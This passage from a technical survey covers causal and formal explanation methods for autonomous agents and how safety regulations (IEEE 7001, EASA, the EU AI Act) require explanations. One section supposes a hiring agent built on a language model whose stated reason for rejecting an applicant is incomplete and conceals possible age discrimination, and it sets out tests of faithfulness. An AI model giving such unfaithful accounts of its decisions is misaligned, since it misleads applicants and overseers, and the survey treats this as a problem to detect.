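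### Causes inside a decision process

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining the decisions of agents that plan with a *Markov decision process*, a model that specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each result, and its reward. The planner chooses actions that maximise the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. The motivating example is a passenger whose car has stopped behind a truck and who may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or broken.

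Nashed and colleagues turn this calculation into structural causal models and look for actual causes, using the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition. One model keeps the agent's policy fixed and asks which features of the current state caused the action. The other asks which rewards, probabilities or values of future states made the planner prefer that action. They also score each cause by its *responsibility*:

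$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

Here |W| is the number of other facts we have to imagine changing before the cause makes a difference. When both of the warehouse robot's sensors report the pallet, each report has a responsibility of 1/2, because it makes a difference only if we imagine that the other sensor did not report the pallet. If only the lidar had reported it, that report would have a responsibility of 1.

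An invented version of the truck example shows a difficulty. Suppose overtaking succeeds with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and otherwise ends in a crash, for a reward of −100. Overtaking then has an expected reward of −1, while waiting earns 2, so the car waits. If the crash probability were 0.05, overtaking would be worth 4.5 and the car would overtake. The crash probability is therefore a cause of the waiting, with a responsibility of 1. So are the penalty for a crash and the rewards for overtaking and waiting, since a large enough change to any of them would reverse the choice.

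Which of these numbers count as causes depends on the alternative values the modeller allows. If the modeller considers only crash probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the crash probability is no longer a cause. The method needs such a list for every numerical quantity, and Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one can be hard. They also let the modeller treat some variables as background, which rules them out as causes. A passenger would probably want the rewards treated as background and the traffic as a possible cause, while the engineer who set the rewards might want the opposite.

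The search for causes among rewards and probabilities is exact for planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead, once the modeller has listed the alternatives. For planners without a fixed limit, the method cuts off distant states and removes some causal links, so the result is approximate. A neural network that has learned a policy doesn't store rewards and probabilities as separate numbers, so they can't serve as causes. For these networks, Nashed and colleagues offer MeanRESP, an algorithm that can estimate each input's responsibility by sampling.

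They also found that people preferred the causal explanations to those from existing heuristic methods. This finding is useful for choosing a format, but we can't use it to judge whether the sampled causes are correct.

### Concepts learned by a second network

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, look for causes among concepts a pilot would use. For one agent, which flies behind a lead aircraft, these include "climb" and "dive". The method leaves the trained policy unchanged and attaches a second network to its last hidden layer. This network represents each concept, then chooses the control commands from those concepts alone.

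Without further training, a concept can appear whenever an action does and still have no influence on it. In one of their examples, a car's policy activates "passenger pickup" although this has no bearing on what the car does. They therefore train the second network to meet three conditions:

- Adding a concept that is absent should not change the command.
- The active concepts should be enough to reproduce the expert's command.
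- The separate effects of the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

Training pushes the network towards these conditions but does not guarantee them, so Rountree and colleagues also estimate afterwards how much of the output each concept caused. These estimates describe the second network, so they explain the aircraft's controller when that network does the flying. If the original policy flies the aircraft and the second network only supplies explanations, the estimates describe an imitation, which may choose the same command for different reasons.

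### What if the problem is a habit?

Some behaviour needs an explanation even though none of the individual actions does. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of all requests. The song may be a reasonable choice on any one occasion, but how often the service plays it needs explaining.

Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour as a function from policies to numbers, where Π is the set of all policies:

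$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Suppose a robotaxi brakes too hard near cyclists. We could collect 200 situations $o_1, \dots, o_{200}$ with a cyclist nearby and average the probability of hard braking:

$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{200} \sum_{i=1}^{200} \pi(\text{brake hard} \mid o_i)$$

The explanandum is now "m(π) is high". As with a hyperproperty, no single run can show whether it is true. The earlier definitions mostly start from an effect on one trace, so they provide no direct way to explain a tendency. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and found that most of the explanation methods in them concern either a single action or the entire policy, and that none lets a user pick out a particular behaviour.

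They deliberately leave "explanation" undefined and don't implement a method, but they describe how existing methods could work with m. One method finds the training data that most influenced m, and another divides m among features of the situation. A third looks for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen value. That change would be a contrastive explanation of a habit.

For the 200 situations, m is exact, because the network supplies the probabilities. It also estimates how the robotaxi behaves in encounters with cyclists generally if the situations are a random sample of those encounters, but it is only a spot check if the engineer picked them by hand. The measure ignores consequences, so a robotaxi could lower its score by braking too gently and hitting more cyclists. Rachum and colleagues chose to ignore consequences because m then takes little compute and is easy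 to trace back to the network's parameters.

### Is a verifiable hypothesis too easy to find?

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* addresses whether the model itself is explainable, without starting from an action or a habit. It represents the model as a graph of calculations and divides it into parts. Each part needs a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if it can be checked in a way the intended audience accepts as adequate.

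The paper's examples come from medicine. One part of a model might calculate $\beta_1(\text{age} - 50)^2 + \beta_0$, with $\beta_1$ positive. The hypothesis could be that risk is lowest at age 50, which a short calculation proves. If another part handles blood pressure, we also need a hypothesis about how the two parts combine, since the model could add the two risks or multiply them. The model is *inherently explainable* if verified hypotheses can cover every part and every combination, up to the model as a whole. The paper applies this test to PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that doctors in New Zealand use, and concludes that it passes.

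This standard is hard to meet when explaining a large network part by part. But the conditions don't specify how informative a hypothesis must be or how small the parts must be. We could treat an entire driving network as one part and offer the hypothesis "it turns camera images into a braking command between 0 and 1". This hypothesis is easy to understand and verify, and it covers the whole network, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the car will brake.

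The paper's more general definition can exclude such answers because it requires an explanation to serve a purpose. An engineer would have to state that purpose as a test. For example, someone who has read the hypothesis should be able to predict correctly, in 95 of 100 new situations, whether the car will brake. A test like this makes the criterion nontrivial, since almost any network passes without one.

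The standard of evidence also depends on the audience. The paper accepts both mathematical proofs and experiments, such as removing part of a network and observing what changes, but acknowledges that experiments show only that a hypothesis is consistent with the observed behaviour. One regulator might accept ten successful experiments while another insists on a proof, so the same network could be explainable to only one of them. An explainability certificate should therefore list which hypotheses have a proof and which have only experimental support.

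A model that fails the criterion may still be explainable, because the paper presents the criterion as sufficient but not necessary. The criterion also covers only the model. A complete account of how a network turns images into commands doesn't describe how those commands change the images it receives next.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

An agent built on a language model can produce a hypothesis about its own behaviour. Suppose an employer replaces the toy screening program with such an agent, and it rejects an applicant and writes that she lacked a certificate. The model generates this sentence in the same way as any other text, so it may describe what usually justifies a rejection rather than what led to this one.

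We can test the claim by giving the agent a copy of the application that differs only in listing a certificate. Because the agent's answers can vary from run to run, we compare probabilities. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability of action a on input x, and let $x^{(j)}$ be the same input with factor j changed. The effect of the factor is:

$$e_j = \pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x^{(j)})$$

Suppose the agent rejects the original application in 90 of 100 runs and the copy with a certificate in 40 of 100. The estimated effect is 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.11 at the 95% level. With ten runs of each and the same proportions, the margin would be about 0.36. If the true probabilities of rejection are 0.9 and 0.4, a spot check with one run of each would show a rejection turning into an offer only 54% of the time.

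A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. Let S be the set of factors that the agent cites, and let C be the set of factors whose effect exceeds some threshold. Two numbers then measure how *faithful* the explanation is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S|} \qquad\quad \text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Suppose the agent cites the missing certificate and a lack of experience, but tests show that the certificate and the applicant's age made the difference. Then one of the two cited factors mattered, and coverage is also 1/2 because the explanation leaves out age. The low coverage is the more serious problem here, since it conceals possible age discrimination. But we can measure coverage only for the factors we thought of changing, and running thousands of tests on those factors makes the estimates of their effects more precise without revealing any others.

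This test is a statistical version of the but-for test, so it also fails when causes are redundant. If there is also a hiring freeze, as on trace C, adding a certificate changes nothing, so the test wrongly counts "she had no certificate" as unfaithful. Changing the factors in pairs, much as the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition allows, solves this case but requires more runs. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, so at 100 runs per pair, testing a single rejection takes 19,000 runs.

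The changed application must also match the original in every other way that could affect the agent's decision. An added line about a certificate makes the application longer, and the agent may respond to the length. Comparing it with a second copy that has an irrelevant line of the same length can rule this out. For an agent that takes many actions, an early change also affects what the agent sees later, so the tester needs a simulator or some other way to repeat the whole run.

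A proof would remove the sampling error, but the verifiers described above are far from able to produce one for a large language model. These models have billions of parameters, while the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested had 17 million. The estimates also apply only to the model version tested, so an employer has to rerun the tests when the vendor updates the model.

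## Which definition fits which safety-critical use?

The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so a rule that requires only "an explanation" leaves it largely unclear what the machine must do. A usable rule has to specify what must be explained, to whom, by when, and how the explanation will be tested. Current standards and laws on autonomous systems usually specify who must receive the explanation, but most set no deadline, and none includes a test as exact as the formal definitions allow.

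### What the rules require

The most specific document is IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE (2021) lists it as active and calls its levels of transparency measurable and testable. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, there are five levels for each group of stakeholders, including users, certifiers and investigators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that came before the final text and give shortened versions of two sets of levels for robots:

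| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | a "why did you just do that?" function | as level 2, in a standard format and with high-level decisions |
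| 4 | a "what would you do if ...?" function | as level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined | as level 4, with tools to visualise the log |

Certifiers need at least documents that show how the manufacturer tested the system. Higher levels add a simulation of the system, and may add source code and details of the training data.

An assessor tests a level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present. A robot that answers every "why" question with "I was avoiding an obstacle" has the function that user level 3 requires. It fails the draft's definition of transparency, which requires honest information relevant to the causes of an action, but an assessor who checks only for the function won't notice. To detect false answers, she needs her own way of finding the causes.

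The minimum is also very low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for one group, so a user manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a system compliant without listing its level for each group would be misleading.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, gives more detail on timing and content in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It distinguishes explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators from explanations for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. For end users, a developer should decide which outputs need explaining, how much detail to give and when to give it. The explanation should be clear and let the user judge whether the system's action was appropriate. For most of these objectives, EASA suggests how a developer could show compliance. But on validity, where formal definitions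 could help most, EASA only tells developers, in a single sentence, to ensure that explanations are valid.

Issue 02 is guidance and not yet law. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. EASA (2026) also put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment until August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human user present.

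ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a technical specification that guides developers, auditors, regulators and end users on the objectives and methods of explainability, including how to evaluate it. It doesn't set requirements for particular machines, so anyone who needs one still has to write it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it doesn't cover safety components of critical infrastructure.

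The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so its start date needs its own check. Neither article applies directly to cars or aircraft. The EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA is drafting its own rules.

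| Rule | Explanandum | Addressee | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 draft, user level 3 | the robot's previous action | user | on request | the function is present |
| IEEE 7001 draft, investigator level 4 | high-level decisions | accident investigator | none for the investigator | the log contains the reasons |
| EASA, Issue 02 | outputs that matter for a task, and behaviour before an accident | end users, engineers, authorities, investigators | the developer sets it | written criteria without a pass mark |
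| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | left open | left open | left open | a choice of evaluation methods |
| AI Act, Article 13 | the system's output | deployer | none for individual outputs | "sufficiently transparent" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the decision and the system's role in it | affected person | none stated | "clear and meaningful" |

Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. The formal definitions could fill some of these gaps, but the right choice depends on what the addressee has to decide:

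| Use | Decision | Definition that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | what to change so that it doesn't happen again | the exact cause, known from the recorder |
| Supervision during operation | whether to intervene now | the agent's beliefs and goals |
| Recourse for an affected person | what to correct or do differently | a change within her power that she knows would have helped |
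| Certification before release | whether to allow the system into use | the minimal temporal sufficient reason, and a check of the other three requirements |

### Accident investigation

Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a parked trailer. Investigators find that its brakes were leaking and its control program had frozen, and that either defect alone would have caused the crash. As with the warehouse robot's two sensors, the temporal cause is "leak or freeze", so fixing only one defect would not have prevented the crash. An investigator has the time and expertise to use an exact answer like this, and a shorter answer could lead to the wrong recommendation.

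An insurer may instead ask whether the leak affected the outcome. If the program froze before it could send a braking command, the leak had no effect. Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, only the freeze is then a cause, provided that the model has variables for whether a command was sent and whether the leak made it fail. EASA's guidance covers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than establish responsibility, so the temporal cause suits them better. A court dividing the damages needs the 2015 definition, though the parties will probably dispute which variables the model should include.

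The investigator can find the cause only if the recorder captured enough data. In Finkbeiner and colleagues' terms, the shuttle should meet the full causal requirement, where the agent is the investigator and she observes the recording. EASA wants investigators to be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs accurately from the recording. If the program is deterministic and the investigators have the right version of it, they can rerun it with one input changed at a time. If the program makes random choices or keeps learning, the recorder must also store those choices or the updated model.

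This also helps to decide when a robot should log its reasons, as level 4 of the IEEE draft requires. Winfield and colleagues describe an imaginary company that designs a vacuum robot for hospitals and chooses level 3, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so investigators could work out its reasons without a log of them. For a learning system, the logged reasons may be the best clue available, but the draft's working group disagreed about whether they are desirable. Reasons that the system generates can contain errors or biases, so the safest choice is to keep the raw data as well and let investigators check one against the other.

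The knowledge operator assumes perfect memory, and in this use the recorder serves as the memory. EASA asks for aircraft to have a crashworthy recorder that keeps its data for a long time without power. The recorder may also have to capture voices and images of a user's workstation, in which case the explanation conflicts with the crew's privacy.

### Supervision during operation

A supervisor watching the shuttle by video may have only seconds to decide whether to override it. She can compare the explanation "It has registered an obstacle and is trying to avoid a collision" with the video. If she sees an empty road, she can order the shuttle to drive on. The exact sensor-level cause would take longer to read and usually wouldn't change her decision. Preferences are also best left out, since a program may invent them and she has no time to check the log.

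EASA's examples of useful content include the system's goal, the context it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. Two pilots with different weather information need to know where each got it, and our supervisor might distrust an obstacle that only the lidar reported in heavy snow. EASA proposes keeping explanations short when time is critical and letting users ask for more.

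The right time for an explanation also varies. If a system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, it should tell the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft flies. In a formal requirement, the deadline for the explanation then falls before the explanandum, so the system has to commit to the action in advance. An emergency stop can't be delayed for an explanation. EASA accepts that in some time-critical situations a real-time explanation doesn't help the user and can be given afterwards.

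Much of the explaining can also happen when users are trained. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users have already learned about a system that helps them interpret its behaviour. Training seems the best place for model reconciliation, because the search for the smallest correction to the user's model is too slow for an emergency but acceptable when preparing a course. A supervisor who has learned in training that the shuttle brakes for plastic bags doesn't need a message about it later.

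EASA treats explanations partly as a way to build trust, although it recognises that a warning about a malfunction should not increase trust. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A test for supervisors should therefore include cases where the shuttle is wrong, and count both the bad decisions supervisors stop and the good ones they override. EASA also wants systems to indicate the confidence level of their outputs. A confidence level may help a supervisor decide how closely to check an output, but it isn't an explanation under any of the definitions here, because it gives no reason for the output.

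### Recourse for an affected person

Suppose a triage program in an emergency department gives a patient low priority because someone typed her pulse as 80 instead of 180. She needs to know that the correct pulse would have moved her up the queue. Finkbeiner and Siber's internal counterfactual requirement fits this case if the alternatives include corrections to her record and exclude changes that nobody could make in time. The requirement should also allow the answer "nothing you could have changed would have helped", so that she knows to ask for a doctor's opinion instead of searching for an error in her record.

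Article 86 does not clearly require this. "Your pulse was normal and you reported no chest pain" might count as the main elements of the decision, and may well be a sufficient reason for low priority. But she can't tell from it whether correcting the pulse alone would have been enough. US credit law has a similar gap. A lender that refuses a loan must give specific principal reasons, usually no more than four, and may not just say that the applicant's score was too low. This rule is more precise than Article 86, but the reasons need not include a change that would have got the applicant the loan.

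The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to explanation is probably not the remedy people need. They argued that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want someone to act, and that auditors who test the system from outside could do more good. Having a nurse retake her pulse helps the patient more than a counterfactual does, but the counterfactual can tell her which part of her record to question. Publishing the triage rules may lead people to report chest pain to be seen sooner. Explaining one decision in terms of that patient's own record reveals less about the rules.

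If she suspects discrimination, she needs a separate requirement, as in the hiring example, and an auditor is better placed to check it than she is.

### Certification before release

A certifier has to find out when the system will brake, including in situations that nobody has seen yet. EASA's goals for development explanations include a clearer link between inputs and outputs and the absence of unintended behaviour. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's minimal temporal sufficient reason suits both goals. It describes every input sequence that leads to braking, so the certifier can compare it with the specification. It would also reveal an undocumented override like the arbiter's maintenance key, which she needs to find even though it was a distraction in explaining one run.

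Nobody can compute such a description for a large neural network. For images, EASA mentions methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts that most influenced the output, as examples that will change as research progresses. These maps can help an engineer find a fault, but a sensible-looking map doesn't rule one out. A proved sufficient reason is stronger evidence, though it covers only one decision and often only small changes to the image. EASA regards assurance of the learning process as a precondition for explainability, because explanations are impractical without confidence in how the system performs. That order makes sense for certification, but investigators need an explanation even if the system has already failed.

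The certifier's other task is to check that supervisors, investigators and affected people will get their explanations. These requirements are hyperproperties, so a few good demonstrations won't establish that the system meets them. She needs a model of the system and of what each person observes. At level 3 for certifiers in the IEEE draft, the manufacturer provides a simulation, which could be a starting point if it is accurate enough.

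### What stronger requirements cost

An exact cause quickly becomes too long to read. If any of ten sensors can stop a vehicle, 1,023 combinations of sensors might have stopped it, and each combination has a different temporal cause. A supervisor who needs only one cause under the 2005 definition needs just one of ten sensor names. This is another reason to give investigators the exact cause and supervisors something shorter.

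A stronger requirement is also harder to verify, but a designer can make verification easier by dividing the system. If a small control program makes the final decision to brake, a tool can check the requirement for that program, while engineers use other methods to test the neural networks that supply its inputs. The overall guarantee is then only as good as those tests, but it is clear which part of the system has a proof.

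A short answer given first may conflict with the complete answer given later. For example, "obstacle" on the supervisor's screen is compatible with "obstacle or steering fault" in the accident report but conflicts with "steering fault" alone. In the second case, a supervisor who acted on the short answer could reasonably feel misled. The short answer should therefore always be part of the complete one, and a designer can make this a requirement. The recorder also has to store everything the complete answer depends on straight away, even if nobody reads it for months.

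No proof about the model can show that it matches the machine, but operators can look for signs of a mismatch. EASA wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions they were designed for, and to record the result. Outside those conditions, a proof about the model may no longer apply. Operators can also check whether the model could have produced each logged run. If it couldn't, the model is wrong. Passing this check for a year makes large omissions from the model less likely, but doesn't prove that the model is complete.

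### A requirement for a driverless shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's control program runs ten steps per second. It brakes hard at a step if at least one of three facts is true at that step: it has registered an obstacle (o), it has received a stop signal from traffic control (t), or it has detected a steering fault (f). The requirement in words is:

*Whenever the shuttle brakes hard, its supervisor can tell within two seconds which of the three facts would have had to be false for it not to brake hard, with none listed unnecessarily.*

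The explanandum is the hard braking, the addressee is the supervisor s, and the deadline is 20 steps. The explanans is a smallest contrastive explanation in terms of the program's own beliefs. For a set S of these facts, the formula $\chi_S$ expresses that S is such an explanation:

$$\chi_S \;=\; \Big(\bigwedge_{c \in S} \neg c \;\;\Box\!\!\to\; \neg\textit{hard}\Big) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{T \subsetneq S} \neg\Big(\bigwedge_{c \in T} \neg c \;\;\Box\!\!\to\; \neg\textit{hard}\Big)$$

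The first part means that the shuttle would not have braked hard if every fact in S had been false. The second part means that no smaller set T would have been enough. The measure of closeness counts only changes to the three facts. The full requirement is:

$$\Box\Big(\textit{hard} \;\to\; \bigcirc^{20} \bigvee_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq \{o,t,f\}} K_s\, \ominus^{20} \chi_S\Big)$$

Here $\bigcirc^{20}$ means "20 steps later" and $\ominus^{20}$ means "20 steps earlier". So 20 steps after any hard braking, there must be a specific set S that the supervisor knows explains the braking. The formula checks her knowledge only at the deadline, because under the knowledge operator she never forgets what she learned earlier. The formula is in YLTL, which has no practical tool yet, but this model is small enough to check by hand.

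Suppose the supervisor's screen shows only one reason at a time and gives obstacles priority. The requirement fails because the screen shows "obstacle" both on a run where the shuttle has registered only an obstacle and on a run where it also has a steering fault. The supervisor may decide that the obstacle is only a plastic bag and order the shuttle to drive on with faulty steering. With a separate lamp for each fact, she can tell all seven combinations apart, and the requirement holds.

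The formula can catch a program change that the seemingly simpler rule of requiring three lamps would miss. Suppose engineers later change the program so that a steering fault causes only gentle braking below 20 km/h. When there is both an obstacle and a fault, both lamps are on at 10 km/h and at 30 km/h, but only the obstacle explains the hard braking at 10 km/h, while both facts belong in the explanation at 30 km/h. If the measure of closeness also counts changes of speed, the formula needs no other revision, and the check now fails unless the supervisor can see the shuttle's speed.

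The formula would also accept a lamp that flashes for a tenth of a second. The designer should add a trace property that keeps each lamp on long enough to read, and test whether real supervisors understand the lamps. The neural network that registers obstacles needs its own tests. If it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, "the shuttle registered an obstacle" is still a correct explanation, so the screen should display those words rather than "there is an obstacle ahead".
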